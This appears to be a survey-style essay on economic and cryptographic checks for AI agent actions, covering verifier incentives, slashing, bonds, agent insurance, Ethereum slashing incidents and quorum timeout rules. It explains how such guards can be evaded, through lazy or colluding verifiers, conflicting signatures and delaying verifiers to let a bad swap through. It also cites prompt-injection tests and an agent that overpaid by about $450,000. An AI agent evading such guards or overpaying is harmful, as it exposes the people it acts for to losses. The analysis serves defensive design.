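A test with an answer that is hard to guess would expose lazy verifiers. *Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) describes such a test for optimistic rollups. Occasionally, a contract selects a validator, which must submit the two hashes that combine to form the latest fingerprint of the rollup's data. A validator that has processed the transactions already has these hashes. One that doesn't answer in time loses part of its deposit. In Lee's model, penalties below $1,000 and tests in fewer than 1% of rounds are enough to keep validators attentive.

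A lazy validator might still get the hashes from another node. A similar test could require a verifier of agent actions to reveal intermediate results from applying a written policy. This would show that its software had processed the transaction, but not that anyone had considered whether the trade made sense.

### Comparing reports

Peer prediction pays verifiers according to how their reports compare with those of others, so it works without a known right answer. Slashing whoever disagrees with the majority is a crude version of this, and it can reward verifiers for approving everything. Zhao and colleagues combine planted errors with payments that give more weight to rare reports.

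In a simplified example with two verifiers, one request in ten contains a planted flag, and a check costs 5 cents. If both verifiers report "fine", each earns 5 cents. If both report the flag, each earns 45 cents, and if they disagree, each loses 45 cents. When the other verifier is honest, one that always reports "fine" gains an average of 4.5 cents per request from agreements and loses 4.5 cents from disagreements, so it earns nothing. One that checks earns an average of 9 cents per request and keeps 4 after paying for the check.

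This works only if the other verifier is honest. If it reports "fine" every time, copying it earns 5 cents for no work, while checking loses 5 cents on average. Zhao and colleagues can protect their payments against some malicious verifiers, but their guarantees assume that the others report honestly. The guarantees also assume that verifiers' mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed, which is doubtful for AI verifiers that share blind spots. The system also needs a rough estimate of how often its flags appear and an upper bound on how often real cheating occurs.

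### Actions that a dispute cannot undo

Even a verifier that checks every action may find a fault too late. The company's swap can execute within Newton's challenge window, and once it has, a dispute can only punish the signers. The prospect of a dispute therefore protects the company only if it deters the fault.

Tomašev and colleagues treat reversibility as one of the main properties of a task. They class trades, database deletions and sent emails as irreversible, and want agents to get explicit confirmation before such actions. They also propose mandatory checks for some kinds of task, including financial transactions, because agents that compete on speed and price have a reason to skip checks. These proposals amount to using optimistic checks when someone can repair the damage and blocking checks otherwise.

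*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents a protocol, Recourse, for agent actions that cause harm the parties can measure and cap, such as deleting too many rows from a database that has a backup. It does not cover actions that the agent's software can simply undo. It also excludes irreversible transfers and leaked data, which need approval in advance.

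Before the agent acts, the parties agree on what it may touch, how to repair damage, what counts as evidence, and the most a claim can pay. The company running the agent locks up a bond. If something goes wrong, the software first restores what it can, and the bond then pays for the remaining damage up to the cap.

In a simulation of database failures, Recourse left 2,470 units of uncompensated harm, compared with 5,000 for a system that had only permission checks and local repair. Payouts accounted for 1,198 units of the reduction, and the other 1,332 came from executing fewer harmful actions. An ordinary escrow company with the same payout rules did equally well, so the blockchain's advantage is that nobody has to trust that company to pay.

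Claims for compensation can be false too, and Recourse relies on volunteers to dispute them. When the simulation included inflated claims that nobody challenged, losses rose about fivefold. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate that a watcher who must match the other side's bond should challenge only if the chance of winning is better than even. With $100 bonds and a $5 inspection, it must exceed 52.5%. This threshold matters most for judgement faults, where a watcher may inspect a claim carefully and still not know how the arbitrators will rule. Fees are a further obstacle for small claims, since settling even an undisputed claim on Ethereum would cost about $167 at typical fees and an ether price of $3,000.

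### Paying the victim

Slashing takes money from the wrongdoer but doesn't necessarily give it to the victim. Suppose seven verifiers approve the bad swap and each loses $20,000. The $140,000 would more than cover the company's $50,000, but if the service burns the money, the company gets nothing. Operator pays successful challengers, which also leaves less for victims. Mamageishvili and Felten note that protocols often burn part of a deposit so that a cheat can't get it all back by challenging itself.

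A service on EigenLayer can redistribute slashed stake to victims. According to EigenCloud, it has to choose this when it creates a group of operators, and it can't change the recipient's address later. Operators and stakers can refuse to join. These rules help because redistribution gives a service a reason to slash people who have done nothing wrong. A thief who gets both the service's slashing keys and the recipient's key can take all the stake that operators have allocated to the group. EigenCloud therefore advises services to add delays and veto periods, which also make victims wait longer.

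Redistribution doesn't yet cover EIGEN, so a fork of that token might ruin lying verifiers without giving the company a way to recover its loss.

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, start from the victim's claim instead. They note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under that cap, a company that pays $200 a month could recover at most $2,400 of its $50,000 loss. In their system, an agent's provider registers specific promises, such as never paying anyone outside an approved list, and puts up money to back each one.

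Software inside the agent's framework records every tool call and sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record, so the provider can't quietly change it later. A user who spots a broken promise posts a bond and files a claim. The provider then has three days to hand over the full record, or it loses the claim. An independent verifier applies the registered rule, and if the agent broke it, the contract pays the user a fixed sum from a reserve the provider funds, which also gives the provider a reason to prevent violations. Recording takes less than 80 milliseconds per tool call, and fees are less than a cent per session on Base.

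Hua and colleagues tested the rules on three sets of recorded agent runs. The rules caught 63.6% of the runs with violations, or 79.8% after the researchers changed two of the test set-ups to record permissions and other details in a structured form. The overall figures depend heavily on AgentDojo, a set of tests in which attackers plant instructions for the agent. The rules caught 93% of the violations there. In the other two sets, which involved customer service and office work, they caught 18%, or 59% with the structured records.

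The rules also flagged 6.7% of the runs without violations, or 7.4% with the better records. At the lower rate, a user who filed a claim after every honest session with a $1,000 promise would win about $67 per session on average. The bond would have to be about $72 to make such claims unprofitable.

The system covers only promises that a program can check from the agent's records. It can detect a payment to an unapproved recipient, but not a foolish trade within the agent's limits. Users also have to trust the verifier and the provider's recording software. The payout is fixed in advance, so it may differ greatly from the loss. Hua and colleagues discuss an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which sent a stranger tokens worth about $450,000 after a request for about $320. With a promised payment cap, the system could have detected the breach, but it would have paid only the amount the provider had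 registered beforehand.

Despite the name, the scheme is closer to a security deposit than to insurance, because the provider covers its own claims instead of pooling risks with others. If a faulty update makes an agent lose $50,000 for each of 100 customers, full compensation takes $5 million at once. The contract pays claims in the order users file them until the reserve runs out, and the rest wait until somebody adds money. Recourse has a similar limit. Its bonds are ten times the maximum payout, and in simulations they covered bursts of eight failures but not sixteen. A dishonest provider could also provoke violations in its own sessions and claim the reserve before its customers do. Customers could see the loss on the blockchain, but too late to claim the money.

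## The September 2025 Ethereum slashings

Models and laboratory tests can suggest what slashing deters, but Ethereum's public record of its validators, which goes back to 2020, shows who loses stake in practice. Each validator regularly signs a vote on which blocks are correct, and sometimes proposes a block. If it signs two conflicting votes, or two blocks for the same 12-second slot, anyone holding both signatures can prove the fault. Ethereum then expels the validator and takes part of its stake.

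On 10 September 2025, 40 validators connected to SSV Network were slashed. SSV Network is a service that splits each validator's key among several operators so that none of them can sign alone. According to its *Post-Mortem* (2025), the first slashing, at 11:51 UTC, affected one validator that had signed two votes for the same voting period. The operators' logs showed only one of the signatures. SSV concluded that the other had come from outside its system and was still asking the validator's owner for an explanation. Cryptonewz's *Ethereum Rare Mass Slashing Event Linked to Operator Issues* (2025) reported that this set-up had moved from another provider, Allnodes, two months earlier, and that investigators suspected a second copy was still running.

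At 13:17, Ethereum slashed 39 more validators, all belonging to the staking company Ankr. SSV contacted Ankr at 13:38, and Ankr shut down the affected operators seven minutes later. By 15:44, Ankr had traced the slashings to a maintenance mistake that started a second copy of the validators outside SSV with the same keys. The two copies signed conflicting votes, although nobody had meant to cheat.

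Press reports differ on how many validators were slashed. Cryptonewz gives 39, while CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* gives 40. SSV's timeline supports 40, because Ankr's 39 do not include the validator slashed that morning.

### How much Ethereum takes

The first penalty is immediate. According to Ethereum's *Beacon Chain* specification, a validator with a balance of B loses

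B / 4,096.

The second, called the correlation penalty, follows about 18 days later:

min(B, 3 × S × B / T),

where S is the combined balance of all validators slashed in the 36 days around the offence, and T is the balance of all active validators. eth2book's *Slashing*, a chapter of Benjamin Edgington's guide to Ethereum, explains the reasoning. One validator that contradicts itself is little threat to the blockchain, but thousands doing so together may be trying to rewrite it.

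A slashed validator also pays for missing its duties until it can withdraw, about 36 days after the offence. Figment's *Beyond the Basics* puts this penalty at about 0.05 ether. The table applies these rules to a validator with the standard 32 ether and sets T to 38.6 million ether, the total in CryptoNinjas' *Ethereum Validator Exit Queue Hits 439K ETH After DeFi Exploit Sparks Rush*.

| Penalty | Only this validator slashed | 5% of all stake slashed |
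|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.0078 ether | 0.0078 ether |
| Correlation | 0.00008 ether | 4.8 ether |
| Missed duties | 0.05 ether | 0.05 ether |
| Total | 0.058 ether (0.2% of stake) | 4.86 ether (15% of stake) |

At $3,000 per ether, the isolated mistake costs about $174. The group with 5% of the stake would lose about $880 million. If a third of all stake were slashed, 3S would equal T and every slashed validator would lose its entire stake.

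Until the Pectra upgrade on 7 May 2025, the initial penalty for a standard validator was 1 ether, 128 times the present amount. Pectra also raised the most that one validator can usefully stake from 32 to 2,048 ether. For a validator of that size, the initial penalty for a single mistake would have been 64 ether at the old rate and is now half an ether.

These formulas cast doubt on the reported losses from September. Cryptonewz wrote that a validator with 2,020 ether had lost about 0.3 ether, or $1,300, and CryptoSlate estimated a possible total of $52,000 by assuming that all 40 validators lost the same amount. But a validator with 2,020 ether should have lost 0.49 ether immediately, so one of the reported numbers is probably wrong. The total also depends on the other validators' balances. At that day's price, the initial penalties would have totalled about $1,400 if all 40 had 32 ether,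 and about $87,000 if all had 2,048. In the second case, each validator would have lost roughly another 13 ether to the correlation penalty. SSV's post-mortem gives no figure for the losses.

The incident also tests an argument from the staking company Chorus One. In *Ethereum's Pectra Upgrade*, Modali and Natale (2025) said the choice between a few large validators and many small ones depends on the operator's priorities, but they counted lower slashing risk as an advantage of small validators, because an operator with 64 of them was very unlikely to misconfigure them all. Splitting the stake helps only if the same error can't reach every validator, and four months later one maintenance error hit 39 validators.

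### Who has been slashed

Consensys, which runs validators, counted 414 validators slashed by February 2024, out of about 1.17 million that had ever joined. As far as it knew, all were slashed because of operating errors. According to MigaLabs' *Slashed Validators Discrepancies in popular Block Explorers* (2024), trackers showed a total of 438 or 439 by September 2024. Rated's *Slashings* has the latest count, 573, which appears to date from mid-2026.

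One mistake can get many validators slashed, so there were far fewer separate mistakes than slashings. The 573 slashings in Rated's data fall on 151 different days. Three companies, Kraken, Bitcoin Suisse and Ankr, account for 257 of the slashings, and people staking on their own account for another 227. Bitcoin Suisse lost almost $200,000 in November 2023, when Ethereum slashed nearly 100 of its validators, according to CryptoSlate.

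eth2book traces almost every case to the same cause as Ankr's, an operator running the same keys on two machines. It lists one exception, which happened in April 2023 and which Consensys's summary overlooks.

### A $25 million gain and a 1 ether penalty

The exception was a deliberate attack on trading bots by two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno. The bots watched for large pending purchases, bought the same token first, and sold it once the purchase had raised the price. The bots sent their trades through a relay, an intermediary that hides a block's contents until the validator whose turn it is signs a commitment to publish them unchanged.

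UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* describes how the brothers got around this. They placed eight bait orders timed for their own validator's turn, and the bots responded. Their validator then signed a commitment with two fields set to zero, which made the block invalid. The relay didn't check those fields and revealed the bots' trades. The brothers then built a second block that kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales of the tokens the bots had just bought.

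Prosecutors say the bots lost about $25 million in 12 seconds. The *Post mortem* by Flashbots, which maintained the relay software, puts the loss at about $20 million. The validator lost 1 ether, then worth $1,800, when Ethereum slashed it for signing two blocks in the same slot.

Ethereum detected the fault and applied the penalty, as the slashing rule's designers intended. But the penalty for a double signature does not depend on what the signer gains. In the one-round condition, the expected loss was $1,800 and the gain was $25 million. Taking the validator's entire 32 ether, worth about $58,000, would not have deterred the attack either. At the same ether price, today's initial penalty would be $14.

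A jury failed to reach a verdict in November 2025, and Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026. Protos' *Code is Law* reported that she found prosecutors had not proved any material misrepresentation, and that she called Ethereum a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She did not rule on whether the conduct was moral or broke other laws. The known companies that run Newton's nodes would probably be in a weaker legal position than the brothers if they had signed a contract promising honest checks. A service that relies on the courts to deter its verifiers should therefore get that promise in writing.

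### Deterrence or lack of opportunity

One known deliberate attack among 573 slashings could mean that the threat of slashing works, or that few validators ever have anything to gain by contradicting themselves. A standard validator controls less than a millionth of the total stake and can't rewrite the blockchain alone. Confirming two conflicting histories would take about a third of the stake, or $38.6 billion at $3,000 per ether. The brothers found a rare situation in which one validator could profit, and they went ahead despite the penalty.

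Undetected double signing is unlikely to explain the low count. *Don't Trust, Verify* found that every apparent case of a slashable act going unpunished was an error in the records of Beaconcha.in, a popular site for looking up Ethereum data. Those errors had made it seem that more than 75% of slashable acts went unpunished. Detecting double signing is easier than checking most agent actions, because a node only has to compare two signatures. According to eth2book, enough volunteers look for conflicts that reports arrive quickly, though one volunteer would be enough. This avoids the verifier's dilemma, but only for faults that take almost no work to check.

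Some misconduct doesn't appear in the slashing record because it isn't slashable. In 2026 somebody diverted the block rewards of 18 validators run by MetaMask, the wallet company, to an outside address. Protos' *MetaMask unstakes $1.4B of ETH after validator rewards stolen* put the loss at less than $1,000, but the company withdrew 17,000 validators as a precaution. Diverting the rewards wasn't slashable because the validators had not signed contradictory messages.

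A low number of slashings is weak evidence of deterrence. Solana, another large blockchain, has relied on its users to agree on a punishment and restart the network without the offender's stake, which has never happened, according to the Solana infrastructure company Helius. Judged only by the number of slashings, Solana's validators would seem better deterred than Ethereum's, even though they faced no automatic penalty.

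Pectra cut the initial penalty for standard validators by a factor of 128, which offers a rough test of whether the size of the penalty affects how careful operators are. Rated counts 92 slashings in the latest year and 50 in the year before. Excluding the 40 on 10 September, the latest year had 52, almost the same as the year before. The numbers are small and the population of validators changed as well, so the comparison can't rule out a modest effect. Deliberate attacks are too rare for a similar test of whether penalties deter them.

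### When a backup machine causes the fault

Ethereum also penalizes validators for missing votes, which gives operators a reason to keep a spare machine. If the spare starts while the main machine is still running, the two may sign conflicting votes. According to eth2book, Vitalik Buterin described the rule against proposing two blocks as a way to discourage people from running a main and a backup node at once.

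For a validator with 32 ether, being slashed now costs about as much as six weeks of missed-duty penalties. A backup validator setup that prevents one day of downtime a year therefore loses money on average if it adds a 3% annual chance of double signing. Before Pectra, when the initial penalty was 1 ether, a 0.2% chance would have been enough to cause a loss.

Consensys uses a signing program that records every recent signature and blocks conflicting ones. This protects a spare machine only if that machine uses the same record. Ankr's second copy ran outside SSV, so SSV's safeguards could not stop it. SSV advises running only one copy and relying on the operators who share the key to keep it online.

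Verifiers of agent actions could make the same mistake. Newton slashes operators for signing conflicting results on one task. Two machines that apply the same rules to the same data will agree, but two copies of a language model may reach different verdicts. A service that uses such models could slash an honest verifier whose backup disagreed with it, unless the service makes the model's output deterministic, as EigenAI does.

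### Whose money pays

Ethereum deducts penalties from a validator's balance, no matter who owns the ether. Ankr stakes ether for customers, so any customers whose ether was in the slashed validators lost some of it unless Ankr covered the loss.

On EigenLayer, the same ether can face penalties from both Ethereum and a service. EllipticPoint, in *Unraveling a Curious Edge Case in EigenLayer's Slashing Accounting*, explains how they combine. Apart from an adjustment for later deposits, the amount a staker can withdraw is

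deposit × share left after the service's slashes × share left after Ethereum's.

Suppose a staker delegates 32 ether to an operator, a service slashes half of it, and Ethereum then takes 16 ether from the staker's validator. The staker can withdraw 32 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 8 ether.

The order in which EigenLayer records events can also change how much a staker can withdraw. In another of EllipticPoint's examples, a service slashes 75% of the operator's stake, Ethereum takes 16 ether from the staker's validator, and the staker adds a second validator with 32 ether. The staker can withdraw 36 ether if EigenLayer records Ethereum's penalty before the new deposit, but only 30 if it records the penalty afterwards, although the second validator did nothing wrong. EigenLayer's developers acknowledged the problem but kept the calculation, explaining that such differences result from the delay in reporting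 Ethereum's balances.

### One stake behind several services

If several services can slash the same stake, each may appear safe on its own even though the services together are not. *The Cost of Secure Restaking vs. Proof-of-Stake* (Mamageishvili and Sudakov, 2026) models this by comparing the stake a group of validators would lose with what it could gain by attacking every service it can. The network is secure if no group would gain more than it lost.

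In a version of their first example, two validators stake $2 million each. Service A, worth $1 million to an attacker, relies on the first validator alone. Service B, worth $3 million, relies on both, and an attack needs more than half of their stake. The first validator could attack A but would lose $2 million to gain $1 million. Together the validators could attack both services, but they would gain $4 million and lose $4 million, so the network is barely secure. With separate stakes for each service, they would need $5 million in total, $1 million more than with shared stakes.

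Now add service C, worth $1 million, which relies on both validators in the same way as B.

| Service | Gain from attacking it | Stake behind it |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $2 million |
| B | $3 million | $4 million |
| C | $1 million | $4 million |
| All three | $5 million | $4 million |

Each service has more stake behind it than an attacker could gain from it. But the two validators can now attack all three services together, gaining $5 million and losing $4 million. Another $1 million of stake would fix this if they split it equally. If one of them added all of it, that validator would hold 60% of the stake behind B and C and could profit from attacking alone.

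To discover this problem, a service needs to know what else its validators have promised to secure and what an attack on those services would be worth, which its own accounts don't show. EigenLayer's original white paper gave a quick test, but Mamageishvili and Sudakov proved that any network that passes it could split its stake into separate, secure portions. The test therefore approves only networks that don't need to share stake, and it would reject the original network of A and B even though that network is secure.

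They also found that combining services can require more stake. In their worst case, ten services that are each secure alone need additional stake of up to nine times the original amount once they share validators. This happens because a validator with a small role in each service may become large enough to attack all of them.

EigenLayer's present rule lets each portion of stake back only one service. Mamageishvili and Sudakov point out that this works like separate stakes, so it removes the saving along with the overcommitment. The restaked ether still secures Ethereum as well. An isolated Ethereum slashing barely affects the money behind a service, but an attack that got a third of all validators slashed would also wipe out their restaked ether, when users might need it most.

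### EigenLayer's own record

When EigenLayer turned on slashing in April 2025, EigenCloud named LayerZero, which passes messages between blockchains, and Infura's Decentralized Infrastructure Network as the first partners to adopt it. As of early December 2026, there was no known primary record of any EigenLayer service slashing a verifier for misconduct.

Such a slash may have gone unnoticed, but EigenLayer's contracts record every slash, so a full search of those records could settle the question. A count of zero would still be hard to interpret, because each service has to define its own slashing conditions and find violations. A service that does neither will never slash anyone, however badly its verifiers behave.

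## A theorem on slashing when messages are delayed

Slashing cannot punish a verifier that withdraws its stake before proof of its misconduct arrives. Partly for this reason, EigenLayer makes stakers wait 14 days to withdraw, but whether any wait is long enough depends on how late a message can arrive. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) proved in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* that if nobody can put a limit on message delays, slashing cannot reliably punish an attacker who holds a third of the stake.

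They study consensus, the process by which the nodes of a blockchain agree on one ordered list of transactions. The attack is a consistency violation, in which honest nodes treat conflicting transactions as final. For example, one node might record that a coin went to Alice while another records that the same coin went to Bob.

### Two kinds of network and one test

In the synchronous setting, every message arrives within a time limit that the protocol's designers know in advance. In the partially synchronous setting, there may first be a period when messages can take arbitrarily long. This period eventually ends, but nobody knows when.

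Budish and colleagues call a protocol "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse" if honest participants can always get back what they invested, and attackers who cause a consistency violation cannot get back everything they invested. The test holds market prices fixed. A crash in the token's price would hurt honest holders as much as attackers, so it doesn't count as a targeted punishment.

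An attack is "expensive" in this sense if the attackers lose any of their stake, whatever they gain elsewhere. A protocol can therefore make attacks expensive and still leave them profitable, so its designers also need to compare the penalty with the possible gain.

### Two groups that cannot hear each other

The impossibility result applies to partially synchronous networks. Standard protocols for these networks can keep working when just under a third of the stake is hostile or silent. Any protocol that can do this fails the test against an attacker with a third of the resources, even if every honest node stays online.

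The proof is easiest to follow with ten equal nodes, seven of which must sign to make a transaction final. Three honest nodes are in the east, three are in the west, and the other four are dishonest. The link between east and west fails, but the dishonest nodes can still exchange messages with both sides.

1. The dishonest nodes join the eastern nodes in signing a payment to Alice. That makes seven signatures, so the payment is final in the east.
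2. They join the western nodes in signing a payment of the same coin to Bob, which becomes final in the west.
3. They ask to withdraw their stake. Both sides approve, because each side has seen only honest behaviour from them.
4. The link recovers, and the honest nodes compare records. The signatures show exactly who cheated, but the cheats have already cashed out.

The eastern nodes can't protect themselves by waiting for messages from the west. They can't rule out that the three western nodes have crashed permanently, and the system has to keep working without them. The western nodes have the same problem. Even a penalty that also harmed honest nodes would not affect the attackers, because they have no stake left to slash.

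In general, if a protocol must keep working when a share s of the stake is silent, an attacker with a share of 1 − 2s can escape punishment. In the example, s is 30% and the attacker needs 40%. If nine signatures were required instead of seven, the attacker would need eight of the ten nodes, but two crashed nodes would then stop the system.

*CoBRA* (2025) extends the impossibility to any mix of malicious validators and merely profit-seeking ones that together exceed a third.

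The attack also works on a network with a known limit on delays if attackers can recover their stake before the slowest message arrives. In the proof, this takes three times the maximum confirmation time, plus the wait to recover the stake after a withdrawal is confirmed. If the maximum confirmation time is one minute and the wait is one hour, the attack takes 63 minutes and succeeds whenever messages can take longer than that. If the wait is 14 days, the two sides would have to be out of contact for more than two weeks.

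### When slashing can work

For reliable networks, Budish and colleagues built a protocol that passes the test as long as attackers hold less than two-thirds of the stake and all honest stakers stay online. Messages usually take about a second, and the protocol runs at that speed. It assumes only that every message arrives within a known period, such as a day or a week, if necessary by some means outside the network.

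Nodes vote three times on each block instead of the usual two, so proof of a conflict reaches every honest node before the attackers can withdraw the stake they used to create it. The honest nodes then agree on a new starting point for the blockchain, without that stake. Attackers lose a third of all stake, the minimum needed to create a conflict. An attacker with half of all stake therefore loses two-thirds of its holding.

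Without the requirement that honest stakers stay online, no protocol passes the test against an attacker with half of the resources, even on a reliable network. The attacker's half can pretend to have been cut off and later publish a conflicting history, and newcomers can't tell which half was honest. Budish and colleagues see this as justifying Ethereum's "inactivity leaks", which gradually reduce the stake of validators that appear absent.

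*Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) describes an attack that needs no network failure. A slashing penalty is a transaction, and validators decide which transactions to include. Would-be attackers first use a smart contract to register their interest, which is not a slashable offence. If too few join, they stop and lose nothing. If enough join to control which transactions become final, they sign conflicting blocks, leave out every slashing transaction and withdraw their stake. Joining is then profitable if the attack yields any gain, however large the stake.

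This coalition has to be larger than one that can only create a conflict, and the model leaves out any fall in the token's price. Verifiers that guard an agent usually can't carry out the same attack, because their stake is on Ethereum and Ethereum's validators decide whether to include the slash. A service that kept its stake on a small blockchain run by its own verifiers would not have that protection.

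### What carries over to agent guards

For an agent guard, the nearest equivalent of a consistency violation is for "allow" and "deny" to each get a quorum of signatures on the same action. With ten equal verifiers and a quorum of seven, at least four verifiers must have signed both verdicts, and their signatures prove that they did.

Suppose the four send "allow" to the company's contract on Base and "deny" to the record on Ethereum that the company's auditor reads. The swap executes, and the four look honest until somebody compares the two verdicts. To punish them, somebody has to make that comparison before they can withdraw their stake.

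EigenLayer's 14-day wait is long enough for most network failures, but the service must still accept the evidence when it arrives. Newton's default challenge window is about 20 minutes, far less than the day or week that Budish and colleagues allow for. If that window applies to conflicting signatures, a half-hour connection failure could let the signers avoid slashing even though their stake is still in place.

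The theorem does not directly cover a single bad approval. If seven verifiers sign "allow" for a swap that empties the company's wallet, everybody sees the same verdict and there is no conflict. The signers lose something only if somebody can show that the approval was wrong, which even a perfect network doesn't guarantee.

The impossibility result doesn't rule out useful guards on bad networks, either. Its proof depends on nodes having to keep confirming transactions while others are silent. A guard can instead require more signatures and refuse the action if they don't arrive, though it must then handle late verifiers.

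### Why silence proves so little

Two conflicting signatures prove that the node that made them is at fault, but a missing signature doesn't prove who is. If a gateway receives no reply, the verifier may have ignored the request, the network may have delayed the reply, or the gateway may never have sent the request. This is one reason Budish and colleagues give for studying conflicts rather than delays. They also consider conflicts more serious, comparing them to money vanishing from a bank account and delays to the bank's computers being down for a few hours.

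*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) describes the same problem among agents that pass a task along a chain. When a task misses its deadline, an auditor collects the agents' signed records and finds the last handover. At least one of the two agents in that handover must be malicious, but the records don't show which, so slashing both could punish an honest agent. Even the conclusion that one of them is malicious assumes that messages between honest agents arrive reliably.

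Under stronger assumptions, a consensus protocol can prove who caused a delay. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Roughgarden and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is possible only if the network is unreliable less than half of the time and fewer than half of the nodes are dishonest.

In their method, nodes record which others they blame whenever the system fails to make progress. In a period when the network works, a majority never blames an honest node, because most nodes are honest and can hear one another. Suppose the network worked in at least 51 of 100 periods, and a majority blamed verifier A in 60. The network failed in at most 49 periods, so it worked in at least 11 of those 60, and A is guilty. The full method can also catch attackers who spread the blame among themselves.

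If up to 40% of nodes are dishonest and the network is bad a fifth of the time, the method can identify close to 30% of all nodes as culprits. It needs a long record, however, and Lewis-Pye and colleagues consider their assumptions plausible over windows of tens of hours. That may be quick enough to identify who stopped a blockchain for a day, but a missed one-second deadline provides only one observation.

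Some blockchains penalise validators much more lightly for being absent than for contradicting themselves. *SoK*, a survey of blockchains based on the Tendermint consensus protocol (not the prediction-market survey of the same name), describes a design that destroys part of a validator's stake for double signing. Under the same design, a validator that misses a set number of consecutive blocks loses its place and may pay a small fee.

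### Deadline penalties in Kalypso and AgentCity

*Slashing in Kalypso* proposes stricter rules for Kalypso, the company Marlin's marketplace where operators produce zero-knowledge proofs for users. A user would set a deadline for each job, and anyone could ask for the operator to be slashed if the proof was late. A program running in trusted hardware would confirm that the job met the conditions for slashing. The published steps include no test of why the proof was late.

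Whoever submits the slashing request receives the operator's share of the job's stake, and the delegators' share is burnt. This gives people a reason to report late jobs, but also to cause them. Suppose the operator staked $2,000 on a job and delegators staked $18,000. An attacker who can flood the operator's connection for less than $2,000 makes a profit, and the delegators lose $18,000. Some of the vaults that hold the stake allow a veto before the slash, which could save an honest operator, but somebody then has to judge what caused the delay.

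*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an economy of AI agents governed by smart contracts. For some tasks, several agents do the same work and compare results. By default, an agent that doesn't submit its result within five minutes loses 50 units of stake, and the comparison continues without it. In the prototype, 50 units are worth about 12 cents, but that is a third of the smallest stake for a task.

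AgentCity also checks that a service is running its registered code and allows two seconds for a reply. A late reply counts as a mismatch and blocks the task. The service's owner normally loses 500 units for a mismatch, ten times the penalty for missing the five-minute deadline. If the contracts apply the published steps literally, an honest owner could lose that much because of a slow connection. Ruan and Zhang present the rule as protection against attackers who stall the system by delaying replies. Blocking the task prevents unverified code from running, but it also lets those attackers stop the task.

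The design is more lenient when an agent finishes its work but can't record the result on the blockchain. It keeps the result and tries again after 30 seconds, 2 minutes and 8 minutes before declaring a failure. Ruan and Zhang rely on the underlying blockchain to handle attacks on the network, and their planned experiment doesn't test such attacks.

Deadline penalties can also encourage verifiers to sign without checking. Suppose a check costs 5 cents, 1% of careful checks finish late, and the penalty for each late reply is $10. Careful checking then costs an average of 15 cents per request. A verifier that approves everything is never late, but it can be slashed for approving a bad request. Suppose one request in 100,000 is bad, challengers catch half of the bad approvals, and the slash is $20,000. Approving everything then costs an average of 10 cents per request. Without the deadline penalty,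 careful checking would cost 5 cents, which is less than approving everything.

Even a verifier that usually checks may approve at the last moment when a check takes too long. Unusual transactions probably take the longest to check and may also need checking the most.

A service can reduce this pressure by withholding the fee for a late reply instead of slashing. With a fee of 20 cents, careful checking in the example would cost 5.2 cents on average, well below 10 cents. The Tendermint survey describes a similar rule that pays only the validators that helped complete a block. Withholding fees still favours speed if a service stops collecting signatures once it has a quorum, as Newton does, because slower verifiers may go unpaid even if they check carefully.

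### When no quorum arrives in time

Suppose five equal verifiers guard the company's wallet and have one second to respond. With a threshold of 67%, four must agree on "allow" or "deny". If only three replies arrive in time, the wallet has no valid verdict, and its contract must either block the swap or allow it.

Whether a one-second deadline is long enough depends on the check. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) measured a system in which several evaluators authorise an agent's action. Decisions took 58 milliseconds on average, and 99% took no more than about 171 milliseconds. Newton's two-round procedure takes about four seconds, so it would always miss the deadline.

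Some timeouts will happen without an attack. If each verifier is late 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two will be late for about one request in 1,000. If each is late 5% of the time, that rises to about one in 44. Verifiers that use the same cloud provider could be late together.

An attacker can also cause timeouts, for example by flooding verifiers with traffic. The table shows the fewest verifiers the attacker must delay or corrupt, assuming the others are honest and judge the swap correctly.

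| Rule after one second without a quorum | To stop a good swap | To get a bad swap through |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Delay 2 | Corrupt 4 |
| Allow | Corrupt 4 | Delay 2 |
| Allow unless a verifier has said "deny" | Corrupt 1 and delay 1 | Corrupt 4, or delay 5 |

Blocking protects the money but lets an attacker halt the agent by delaying two verifiers, which can be profitable. Suppose the agent needs to add collateral to a $50,000 loan during a crash, and the lender pays a 5% bonus to whoever liquidates the loan. An attacker who delays the verifiers until the loan can be liquidated could collect $2,500 without corrupting anyone.

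Allowing the swap removes that weakness but makes the check easy to bypass. If all five verifiers would reject a theft, delaying two leaves only three denials, and the theft goes through. The attacker no longer has to bribe four verifiers, and no verifier can be slashed for a false approval because none has signed one.

Allowing a swap after a timeout can be riskier than ordinary failure rates suggest, because attackers choose when to cause a timeout. If timeouts were random and one swap in 1,000 were bad and would lose the whole $50,000, allowing a swap after a timeout would cost $50 on average. Blocking a good swap could easily cost more, since a 1% price move on $50,000 is $500. But somebody who has tricked the agent into proposing a theft will delay the verifiers at that moment, so swaps that time out are more likely to be bad than the average swap.

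The third rule makes theft harder, because a single denial that arrives in time stops the swap if no quorum forms. But one corrupt verifier can block a good swap once the attacker has delayed another verifier, and an attacker who can cut off the whole group can still carry out the theft. Counting only the verifiers that reply in time would be worse, because one corrupt verifier could approve a theft alone once the attacker had delayed the other four.

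Systems built to control agents tend to block when they can't reach a decision. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a gate that refuses an agent's action if a timeout, a failure or a missing policy prevents one. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar rule to withdrawing an agent's permissions. Under its rule, if the result is unresolved, neither a timeout nor a majority vote counts as confirmation that a permission is no longer in use.

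Blocking is the better default for most of the company's payments, because the company can retry a delayed swap but may never recover stolen money. It could make narrow exceptions for urgent actions that offer a thief little. For example, the wallet's contract might let the agent add a limited amount of collateral to the company's own loan after a timeout, provided the contract itself checks the loan, the amount and the account. An attacker who delayed the verifiers could then no longer force the liquidation, and could at most make the company add collateral it didn't need.

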